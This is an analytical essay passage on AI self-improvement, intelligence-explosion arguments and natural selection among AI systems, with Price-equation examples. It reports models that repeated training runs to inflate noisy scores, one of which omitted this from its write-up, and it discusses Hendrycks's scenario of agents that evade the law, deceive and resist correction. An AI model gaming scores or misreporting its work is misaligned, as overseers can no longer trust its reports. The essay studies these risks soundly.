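Samuel's checkers program improved its judgement of positions through practice. As he explained in 1959, one copy of the program, Alpha, played another, Beta. At each move, Alpha compared its score for the current position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. The second score was usually more accurate, so Alpha adjusted the weights it gave to features of the position to bring the first score closer to the second. Beta's weights stayed fixed during the game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights, so Alpha then faced a stronger opponent. Samuel still chose the features and programmed it to treat having more pieces as good, and the program never reached championship strength.

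AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, needed much less human help. Its builders gave it the rules of chess and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network estimates who will win and which moves are worth examining. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network alone. After AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself this way, training adjusts the network so that its preferred moves are closer to the search's choices and its forecasts are closer to the game's result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the search keeps producing better moves for the network to learn from.

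In 2018 David Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* that AlphaZero, after about 44 million training games, had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program already far stronger than any human. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its judgement more than made up for searching a thousand times more slowly.

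### Practice on checkable answers

Board games have a built-in test of success, because the rules determine who has won. Some other work can be tested too. For example, a computer can run a piece of software to test whether it behaves correctly, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical argument written in its language.

AI companies use such tests to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model first learns to predict human writing. It then makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. The trainers supply the problems and the checker, but they do not need to know how to solve the problems themselves. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts,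 and training can then reinforce the steps that worked. As the model improves, it begins to solve problems that it used to fail every time.

The method can't help with a problem that the model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. It also reinforces wrong answers that a faulty checker accepts, because they earn the same reward as correct ones.

### Pooling imperfect teachers

A system can even surpass its teachers by imitating them, if it has many teachers who make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion games from the public server Lichess, kept only those of players below a chosen rating, and trained a network to predict the next character in a game's written record. They never showed it a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

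Each network's strength was estimated from 300 chess games against Stockfish at three reduced levels. The network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a 450-point lead gives an expected score of about 93% against the weaker player. But a third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players.

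The explanation lies in how the network chooses a move. For each position, it gives every move a probability that roughly matches how often its teachers played that move. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it copies their blunders too, and Zhang and Zhu's team proved that such an imitator cannot outdo its best teacher. But the user can set a temperature, τ, and the program then raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most popular moves.

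Imagine a position in which 40% of players find the right move, while the other 60% divide equally among six bad ones:

| Temperature | Chance that the network plays the right move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.99% |

Running the network at a low temperature works like taking a vote among the players it learned from. Most players get the position wrong, but the right move wins easily because the wrong votes are scattered. The best results in the study came at a temperature of 0.001. On average, lowering the temperature raised the network's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move, but in a few positions the gain was more than five. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder at a critical moment, and the vote removes many of those blunders.

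A vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the teachers share. If the 60% had all fallen for the same trap, the network would have fallen for it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is roughly why the third network failed. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player is not just random errors. They also found less variety in the players' moves in the data that included stronger players.

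The teachers' combined knowledge therefore limits what pooling can achieve. The chess networks surpassed their teachers but not the best human players, since many people are rated far above 1500. The researchers note that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could devise. Search, self-play and reinforcement learning do not have this limit, because their standard of success does not come from human examples.

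### Mathematics in 2026

Leading models now combine these methods. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, practise on problems whose answers can be checked, and search for solutions by making many attempts or working through a problem at length. Mathematics is the clearest example of how far this can take them.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had verified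 every step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

This was the most famous of many results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls the systems superhuman at this task. In October OpenAI had released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. It estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

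The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, which a text nobody can follow is not. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". That is a real gap if the goal is understanding, but Alpöge and Claude did find out whether the hypothesis is true. Understanding can also come later. Human experts had already unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, which is the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

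### Where answers are hard to check

The results are much weaker where checking an answer is slow, expensive or a matter of opinion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new way of training AI. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips, worth thousands of dollars. Epoch compared their inventions with a method from a recent human paper that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

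OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. The figure is 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score, although both had written in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up.

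In this test, an answer could be checked by measuring whether the training method raised the score. But each check required an expensive experiment, so the models could make relatively few attempts, and the score was noisy enough that a method that did nothing could appear to raise it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems doesn't require such expensive checks or rely on such a noisy score.

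*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on another study, which gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both results.

Research also requires judgement about which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then rescore the proposals. The paper uses these scores to form 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal. The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, while the estimate for human researchers was 77%. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations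 of the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing could explain their results.

TASTE is an odd test of whether machines surpass people because it treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The researchers' own agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. A low score may therefore mean poor judgement or just different judgement, and the only way to find out would be to carry out the proposals and see which worked.

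AI models are also weak at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Individuals, groups and kinds of task

Premise 1 is true for tasks whose results are easy to check reliably, if machines are compared with individual people. No person can beat the best chess programs, and no mathematician has ever settled open problems at the rate models reached in 2026.

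It is also true of some groups. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and a professional mathematician and Claude together outdid everyone who had tried without such a machine. Claude did much of the work, but it had learned from what mathematicians had published.

Premise 1 remains unproven for tasks whose results are slow to check or whose checks are disputed, even when machines are compared with individual people. No known machine yet outdoes people across the whole range of tasks. But the premise is about what humans *can* build, and current failures do not show that a better machine is impossible. People learn judgement, often from a modest number of slow lessons, so there must be some way to learn it.

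### Good's argument and Chalmers's assumption

Machines might surpass people at AI research itself. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, published a famous argument based on this possibility. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left humans far behind.

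Good's reasoning has two gaps. He compared the machine with any one person, but large organisations build AI. He also did not say how much better each machine would be than the last. If the gains shrink quickly enough, each machine can improve on the last without any of them becoming much better than the first.

Chalmers tried to close the second gap in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, which holds that any rise in intelligence brings a matching rise in skill at designing intelligent machines. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, it is also at least 10% better at designing machines, so its successor should be at least 10% more intelligent than it is. After enough generations, a machine would be as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

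### How gains add up

If g₁ is the gain in the first generation, g₂ the gain in the second, and so on, then ability after n generations is the starting ability multiplied by

(1 + g₁)(1 + g₂) … (1 + gₙ).

If each generation has 20% more ability than the last, as the proportionality thesis would allow, ten generations multiply ability by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. A hundred generations multiply it by about 83 million.

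Now suppose the first gain is 20% but each later gain is half the one before: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Ability reaches 1.32 times its starting level after two generations and 1.42 times after four, but it never exceeds about 1.46 times. There is no explosion, even though every machine in the series is better than its maker, as Good's argument requires.

Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. If the first gain is 20% and the next ones are a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, ability grows without limit, though it takes nearly 6,000 generations to reach the sixfold increase that steady 20% gains produce in ten. Whether there is a ceiling depends on whether the gains add up to a finite total, as they do in the halving case, where the total is 40%.

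Speed also depends on how long each generation takes. If each one takes a year, steady 20% gains produce the sixfold increase in ten years. But a machine that is 1.2 times as able might also finish its successor 1.2 times as fast. The generations would then take 1 year, 0.83 years, 0.69 years and so on, and in theory infinitely many of them would fit into six years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have this kind of growth, called hyperbolic growth, in mind. No physical process can go through infinitely many generations in six years, so the practical question is how far the growth would get.

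### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has justified these assumptions about growth. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but sees no good reason to expect them to become thousands of times more intelligent soon afterwards.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, while in the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept doubling their capacity about every two years, but the amount of research needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve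 this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

He adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a job without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the job goes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be running experiments, building chip factories or generating electricity. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings.

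Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence. Chalmers pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

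These objections make an unlimited explosion implausible, but the argument from ideas is weaker than it looks. The eighteenfold rise in chip research came over about 21 doublings of capacity, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. If the chips had done the research themselves, progress would still have accelerated as long as each doubling made research more than 14% faster. Falling returns would slow self-improvement only if research got harder faster than the machines got better at it. Whether that would happen is an open question. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a better reason for doubt, since power stations would still take time to build even if the software became more capable.

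The evidence from chess ratings is also ambiguous. Ratings use a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the same progress can look explosive or slow depending on the scale chosen.

### What AI-run research has shown so far

The evidence on AI systems doing AI research on their own fits the fading gains better than steady 20% gains. In Epoch's test, the best model recovered only 15% of the improvement from one human idea, by reusing old methods. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that probably had the human paper in its training data, did better by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory. Neither model matched the human result, so they aren't ready to make the next advance alone.

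When AI improves on human work, it often refines what people have already found. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes such shallow improvements from deep ones. One AI system made chip-level code more than 15% faster than the best human version, and the experts who had set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The essay's example of a deep contribution is Muon, a training method that people devised in 2024 and that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%. A new design creates more things to refine, whereas refinements of a fixed design eventually run out.

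The results are different when people and AI work together. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites estimates by the research organisation METR of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, more than ten doublings. AI contributed by writing and checking code for the people building the next models.

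If these gains were compounding, the trend should keep getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves against four measures of ability. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures. The best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for the "reasoning models" that appeared in 2024. This looks more like a single improvement in method than continuous compounding, although several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

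A straight line on Epoch's logarithmic scale means steady percentage growth in METR's measure, so overall progress has so far resembled the 20% case. But people supplied many of the ideas and companies kept buying more chips, so this growth does not show what AI could sustain alone. The test of AI working alone is also weak evidence, because it covered one invention and the models that took it without prior knowledge are no longer the newest. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

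Premise 1 doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because a machine that starts at human level and stops at 1.46 times that level has still surpassed its makers. Compounding mainly affects how much time people have to respond and how soon AI systems might be choosing their own successors. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the critics, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do by enough to matter for safety.

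## When natural selection applies to AI systems

Premise 2 holds that natural selection will act on AI systems. Selection only requires a population to meet Lewontin's three conditions: variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Hendrycks calls heredity "retention", because ideas and products can persist without reproducing. The systems don't have to copy themselves, since people can copy them. Premise 2 also doesn't depend on premise 1, because selection can act on systems of any intelligence.

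If every company ran identical copies of one model, there would be no differences to select between. If developers built each model without borrowing anything from earlier ones, one model's success would not affect the next. And if all models spread equally fast, the mix of models would change only by chance.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection and that only the strength of the selection is in doubt, but the direction of change is also in doubt.

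### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks expects many different AI systems rather than a single one that suddenly outgrows the rest. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so they will adapt systems to their own purposes. He adds that a varied group of systems makes fewer mistakes than one system, and that variety protects against a shared weakness, as it does when farmers plant several kinds of seed. These two benefits show only that variety would be useful. The point about users is stronger because the variety already exists. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. The variety that natural selection requires could still disappear if one company supplied the whole world with one system, which Hendrycks describes in a short story and considers highly improbable.

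AI systems can inherit traits from earlier ones in several ways. Developers copy a model outright, fine-tune it (train it further on new material), imitate a rival's design, or train one system on the behaviour of another. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse data and designs that worked before. Hendrycks concludes that any of these is enough for heredity, which requires only some similarity between one version and the next.

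Laufer and his co-authors tested for family resemblance by comparing the descriptive records attached to each model, which include details such as its licence, languages and task. Models from the same family had more similar records than models picked at random. However, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, since two siblings each have their own errors while a parent and child are separated by only one set. Siblings are more alike because developers tend to make the same changes, such as dropping languages other than English and choosing more permissive licences. The records describe how a model is labelled better than how it behaves, so the study is only indirect evidence that behaviour passes from one model to the next.

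As for fitness, Hendrycks points out that people adopt systems that are accurate, cheap and efficient. They also adopt systems that merely appear useful, and keep those that are awkward to remove. (He also argues that selfish systems will spread fastest, which is part of premise 3.) Models on Hugging Face differ in how many descendants they have. When Laufer's team collected the data, IBM's Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own.

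Unequal numbers of descendants do not prove selection, because a model can have many by luck. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith: the trait must be part of the reason its bearers spread, and copying must not itself push the trait in one direction. Lewontin's original wording, which *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) quotes, also required more than "some similarity". How much parents contribute to later generations had to be correlated with how much their offspring do.

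AI systems plainly meet the loose version of the conditions for natural selection, but they do not clearly meet the strict version, because the changes that developers make on Hugging Face have a common direction. Selection can still act on such a population, but the favoured trait may not become more common.

### What the population consists of

Anyone who applies the conditions for natural selection has to decide what the members of the population are. Biologists call this the unit of selection and usually choose the individual organism, but there are several candidates in AI.

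Suppose a company replaces a popular model with a successor trained by the same recipe, and a rival company adopts the recipe too. The old model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, are no longer used, but its family has survived and the recipe has spread. Whether this counts as success or failure depends on whether one is following the weights, the family or the recipe.

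A computer copies a model's weights exactly, so heredity is perfect but copying produces no variation. New variants come from further training. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) therefore treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. On this account, a training run is part of a model's development, like an organism's growth, because even millions of adjustments change one model rather than selecting among competing models.

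Design ideas spread between laboratories as well as from one system to its successors. An agent with weak constraints might lose its customers while the technique behind it becomes standard. Similarly, Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built Edge on Chrome's technology.

Prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what role to play, can also be the unit of selection. Two agents with identical weights may behave very differently if their prompts differ, and rewriting a prompt takes almost no effort.

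Companies vary, keep many of their habits from year to year, and grow or fail at different rates. But there are few leading AI companies, so luck affects which ones succeed more than it would among a million prompts. A company may also grow because it has cheap computing power, and its habits then spread whether or not they contributed to its success.

The choice of unit can change what selection favours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models lineages of AI systems whose copies run on shared infrastructure, so one failure can affect every copy. If the copies act independently, a lineage in which some copies help people and others only replicate themselves can outgrow one whose copies are all of one type, because some of its copies do well in good times and others do well in bad times. If all the copies act as one, mixing the types has no such advantage, and a lineage of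 a single type does best.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that works for any of these units. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is the value of some trait in one member of the population, and z̄ is the average value. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
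- w is a member's relative fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. The average of w is therefore always 1.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait: the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies.
- Δz, in the last term, is the difference between a member's trait value and the average value among its copies.
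- E is the average over all members of the present generation.

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The other term is the part due to transmission, which includes any change in the trait between a member and its copies, whether accidental or deliberate.

Lewontin's conditions follow from the Price equation. If members of a population do not vary in the trait, or if the trait is unrelated to how fast they spread, the covariance is zero. If copies do not resemble their parents at all, the transmission term cancels the effect of selection.

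The equation follows from the definitions of its symbols, so it is always true but predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to the footballers' joke that a team wins its next match by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is vital information for a child who has never seen football. The equation is similarly useful for AI because it identifies two things that have to be measured, while the argument for premise 2 usually mentions only one of them, selection.

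### A worked example

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 AI agents in use have weak constraints. In Hendrycks's illustration, owners tell the weakly constrained agents not to get caught breaking the law and tell the strict ones never to break it. The weakly constrained agents get more done, so people make 1.2 copies of each for every copy of a strict agent. Let z be 1 for a weakly constrained agent and 0 for a strict one, so that the average, z̄, is the share of agents that are weakly constrained.

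After one generation there are 120 weak agents and 900 strict ones, 1,020 in all, and the weak share has risen from 10% to 11.76%. The average agent leaves 1.02 copies, so in the equation a weak agent has w = 1.2/1.02, or about 1.176. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.176 − 0.1, which is 0.0176. The transmission term is zero because every copy is faithful.

Each generation multiplies the ratio of weak to strict agents by 1.2. The ratio begins at 1 to 9 and has to grow ninefold for the two kinds to be equal, so the number of generations is

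ln 9 / ln 1.2 ≈ 12.

After another 12 generations, weak agents make up about 90% of the population.

Now suppose that developers inspect the first generation of copies and restore strict constraints in 15% of the weak ones. They correct 18 of the 120, leaving 102 weak agents out of 1,020, or 10%. Selection raised the share by 1.76 percentage points, and transmission lowered it by the same amount. Doing this once delays the rise by only one generation, but correcting the same proportion every generation keeps the share at 10% indefinitely.

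The long-run share depends heavily on how many copies they correct:

| Weak copies corrected in each generation | Weak agents' eventual share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 17% or more | 0% |

The population meets Lewontin's conditions throughout, and the weak agents always leave 20% more copies, yet the results range from weak agents taking over completely to disappearing. Selection alone could also reverse the direction of change. If customers disliked weak agents enough to make only 0.8 copies of each, the weak agents' share would fall to about 8% in one generation.

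Even average fitness does not have to rise. It must rise if copying is faithful, and in the example the average number of copies goes from 1.02 to about 1.024, but with the 15% correction it stays at 1.02. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* shows that, without further assumptions, average fitness can fall to zero when AI systems design their own successors, because nothing guarantees that a successor is as fit as its designer.

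### An experiment with prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which both terms of the equation appear. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents earned money for answering an arithmetic question with five-digit numbers. In one market, they paid a heavy fine for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fine but were charged for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. Neither the agents nor the model that reworded the prompts was told the rules.

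Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market where errors cost money and fell from 37% to 10% in the one where words cost money. The fall was a side effect: working through a calculation takes words, so prompts that suppressed the working survived, including one that began "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy moved in opposite directions even though both markets met Lewontin's conditions.

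Pilgrim's team also ran a version without payments, in which they removed two agents at random in each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it suggests that rewording alone tends to produce prompts that encourage careful working, which would be a transmission effect. Some of the improvement in the market that punished errors may have had the same cause. Although fitness played no part in which lineages survived, on average fewer than seven of the original 20 lasted to the end, and the largest made up about a third of the final population.

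The researchers set up the conditions deliberately and used one model and one kind of task. They showed that selection can change how AI agents behave without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in real markets. Dalla Riva doubts that commercial markets are orderly enough for theories about where selection will lead to apply. Those theories assume, for example, that tasks stay roughly the same and that a model's fitness does not depend much on its rivals.

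### Cowen's complaint

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the lack of such calculations soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared in 2023. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one. He wanted a model to reflect that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He also wanted it to include people's ability to reward an AI by contract for good results, much as employers do with staff, and to stop investing in systems that shirk.

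The worked example partly meets this demand by including human choices in both terms. What people like affects w, and what developers correct affects Δz. But the figures of 1.2 and 15% are invented, and the example keeps them fixed, whereas real customers and regulators might react as weak agents became common. It also leaves out contracts. The example supports Cowen more than Hendrycks, because we cannot tell from the verbal argument which row of the table we are in until someone measures how fast the variants spread and how often people correct them.

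*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* goes further towards what he asked for. In this model, a system that helps people gives up a fraction c of the resources it could have spent on replication. People give a reward, worth B on the same scale, to a helpful system with probability s and to an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Selection favours systems that always help if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c, with s greater than ½.

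If people reward the right systems three-quarters of the time, selection favours helping only if the reward is at least twice what a system loses by helping. If they choose no better than chance, selection never favours helping, however large the reward. This answers Cowen's request for a model, though nobody has measured its quantities either.

### Generations and calendar time

The Price equation gives the change per generation, however long a generation lasts, and Hendrycks rightly says that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. The 12 generations in the example take three years if each lasts three months, 12 years if each lasts a year, and 300 years if each lasts 25 years, like a human generation.

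The number of generations needed depends on how rare the variant is at first and how large its advantage is. With the same 20% advantage, a variant that begins as one in a million needs about 76 generations to reach half the population, while one that begins at 10% with only a 1% advantage needs about 220. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best-adapted type is rare enough, and that a population adapts faster if its members can also learn and pass on what they have learned. Imitation has a similar effect. If one in ten copies of the strict agents adopted weak constraints in each generation, the share of agents with weak constraints in the example would pass half in four generations instead of 12.

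Hendrycks wrote that several generations of AI could pass in "a matter of minutes", and millions or billions in a human lifetime. A million generations in 80 years is one every 42 minutes, and a billion is one every two and a half seconds.

The main AI models of 2026 are far from this. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* puts the present cycle of training and deployment at between three months and a year. That allows at most about 320 generations in 80 years, about 3,000 times fewer than a million. Developers also do not usually change a model's weights between releases. Anthropic, for example, states that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will remain the same underlying model for as long as it is available. The millions of adjustments within a training run do not count as generations if, as Dalla Riva argues, they are development and not selection.

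Other units have much shorter generations. A round of Pilgrim's experiment required one short answer from each agent, and in the market that penalized errors, the researchers replaced only about 19 agents per run before accuracy reached 94%. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. They also compare evolution to the way about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, by trying many approaches and building on the promising ones. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the agents had reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours and then verified it in Lean. In that case, however, approaches to a proof competed, and the models did not change.

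Generations lasting minutes are therefore realistic for prompts and pieces of code, but not for newly trained models. Hendrycks was describing future systems that would design their own successors, so this doesn't refute him. It does make the problem somewhat less urgent, but at the present pace a variant with a 20% advantage could still grow from a tenth of the population to half in three years, which is less time than many governments take to pass a law.

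Faster copying would not speed up every kind of selection, because some differences in fitness take time to appear. A test can show within seconds that one agent uses fewer words than another. But if an agent tends to break the law and its owner is fined for it two years later, thousands of generations may pass before the fine can affect which agents people copy.

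## Which traits selection would favour

Premise 3 claims both that selection will favour more intelligent systems and that it will favour systems that promote their own spread. Neither claim implies the other. A highly intelligent system could serve its owner faithfully, and a computer virus a few hundred bytes long can spread while harming computer users.

### Intelligence in nature

Intelligence takes a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Intelligence raises fitness only if its benefits in food, safety or offspring outweigh its drawbacks. A young sea squirt uses a simple brain to find a rock to settle on, then digests most of that brain once it has attached itself for life.

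Most living things have never had a brain. *The Woody Planet* puts the carbon in all living things at about 550 billion tonnes, of which plants hold 450 billion and all animals, including humans, only 2 billion. The shares in *Environmental Galenics* imply about 70 billion tonnes for bacteria. Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms, about 18% of it carbon, contain roughly 0.07 billion tonnes, so bacteria hold about a thousand times as much carbon as humanity.

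The most intelligent animals alive today are nevertheless far more intelligent than anything alive a billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the maximum can rise like this without evolution pushing towards intelligence. Life began close to the lowest possible complexity, so lineages that changed at random had room to move in only one direction. He compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter, who ends up in the gutter without heading for it because the wall stops him on the other side.

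A small model shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at complexity 0. At each step, every lineage is equally likely to go up or down by one, except that a lineage at 0 stays there instead of going down. After 100 steps, the average complexity is about 7.5 and the maximum is probably above 30. After 400 steps, the maximum is probably above 60. In both cases, 0 is still the most common level.

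Gould's argument removes the evidence for a general trend, but it doesn't show that intelligence is never an advantage. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved it separately, which suggests that selection favoured it in several ways of life.

Weight is also a poor measure of influence. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplies the mass of living things by the distance they travel, and calculates that passenger cars alone move about as much in a year as all life on Earth. Since one fairly rare species has changed the planet this much, the argument about AI depends less on whether most systems become intelligent than on whether the most intelligent ones keep improving and gain influence.

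### Intelligence in markets

Unlike bacteria, AI systems develop in an environment where people pay directly for capability. For example, a company will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

How much more a buyer should pay for a more accurate model depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per task and is right 98% of the time, while another costs 10 cents and is right 99% of the time. Over a hundred tasks, the better model costs $9 more and prevents one mistake on average, so it is worth buying only if a mistake costs more than $9. A company sorting customer emails would buy the cheaper model, and a hospital checking prescriptions would buy the better one. AI companies therefore sell small "mini" models alongside their best ones. In the market that charged Pilgrim's agents for every word, selection even favoured prompts that made the agents worse at arithmetic.

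The pressure for more capable models is greatest where buyers compete with each other. A trading firm or an army gains little from a good model if its rival has a better one, so each has a reason to keep paying for improvements. Their demand can keep raising the capability of the best models even if most buyers are content with cheap ones.

Competition also reduces the benefit of being intelligent. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simulation in which AI models, usually four at a time, ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Twelve of the models had also run such a business alone, earning an average profit of $3,076, compared with $1,447 in competition. The largest falls were among the leading models, which may simply have had the most to lose.

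The first half of premise 3 therefore holds in a limited form. Markets probably favour greater intelligence in the most capable systems, for tasks where mistakes are costly or rivals are strong, but leave plenty of room for simple systems. Roughly the same thing happened in nature, although demand from buyers who want capability should raise the maximum level of intelligence faster than drift would.

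### What counts as selfish

The second half of the premise concerns selfish traits. One of Hendrycks's examples is that male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without cubs is readier to mate. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made a lion care for all cubs would spread more slowly than one that made him kill his rivals' young.

Hendrycks also writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, though without intent. By that standard, spreadsheet software was selfish when it replaced bookkeepers. If "selfish" describes any useful machine that puts somebody out of work, selection will certainly favour selfish AI, but this would be nothing new. The alarming claim is that selection will favour systems that deceive people, gather power and resist correction.

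Hendrycks expects this because an agent with fewer scruples has more options. He also argues that the mechanisms that produce altruism and cooperation in nature would not lead AI systems to treat people well.

### Kin selection and copies

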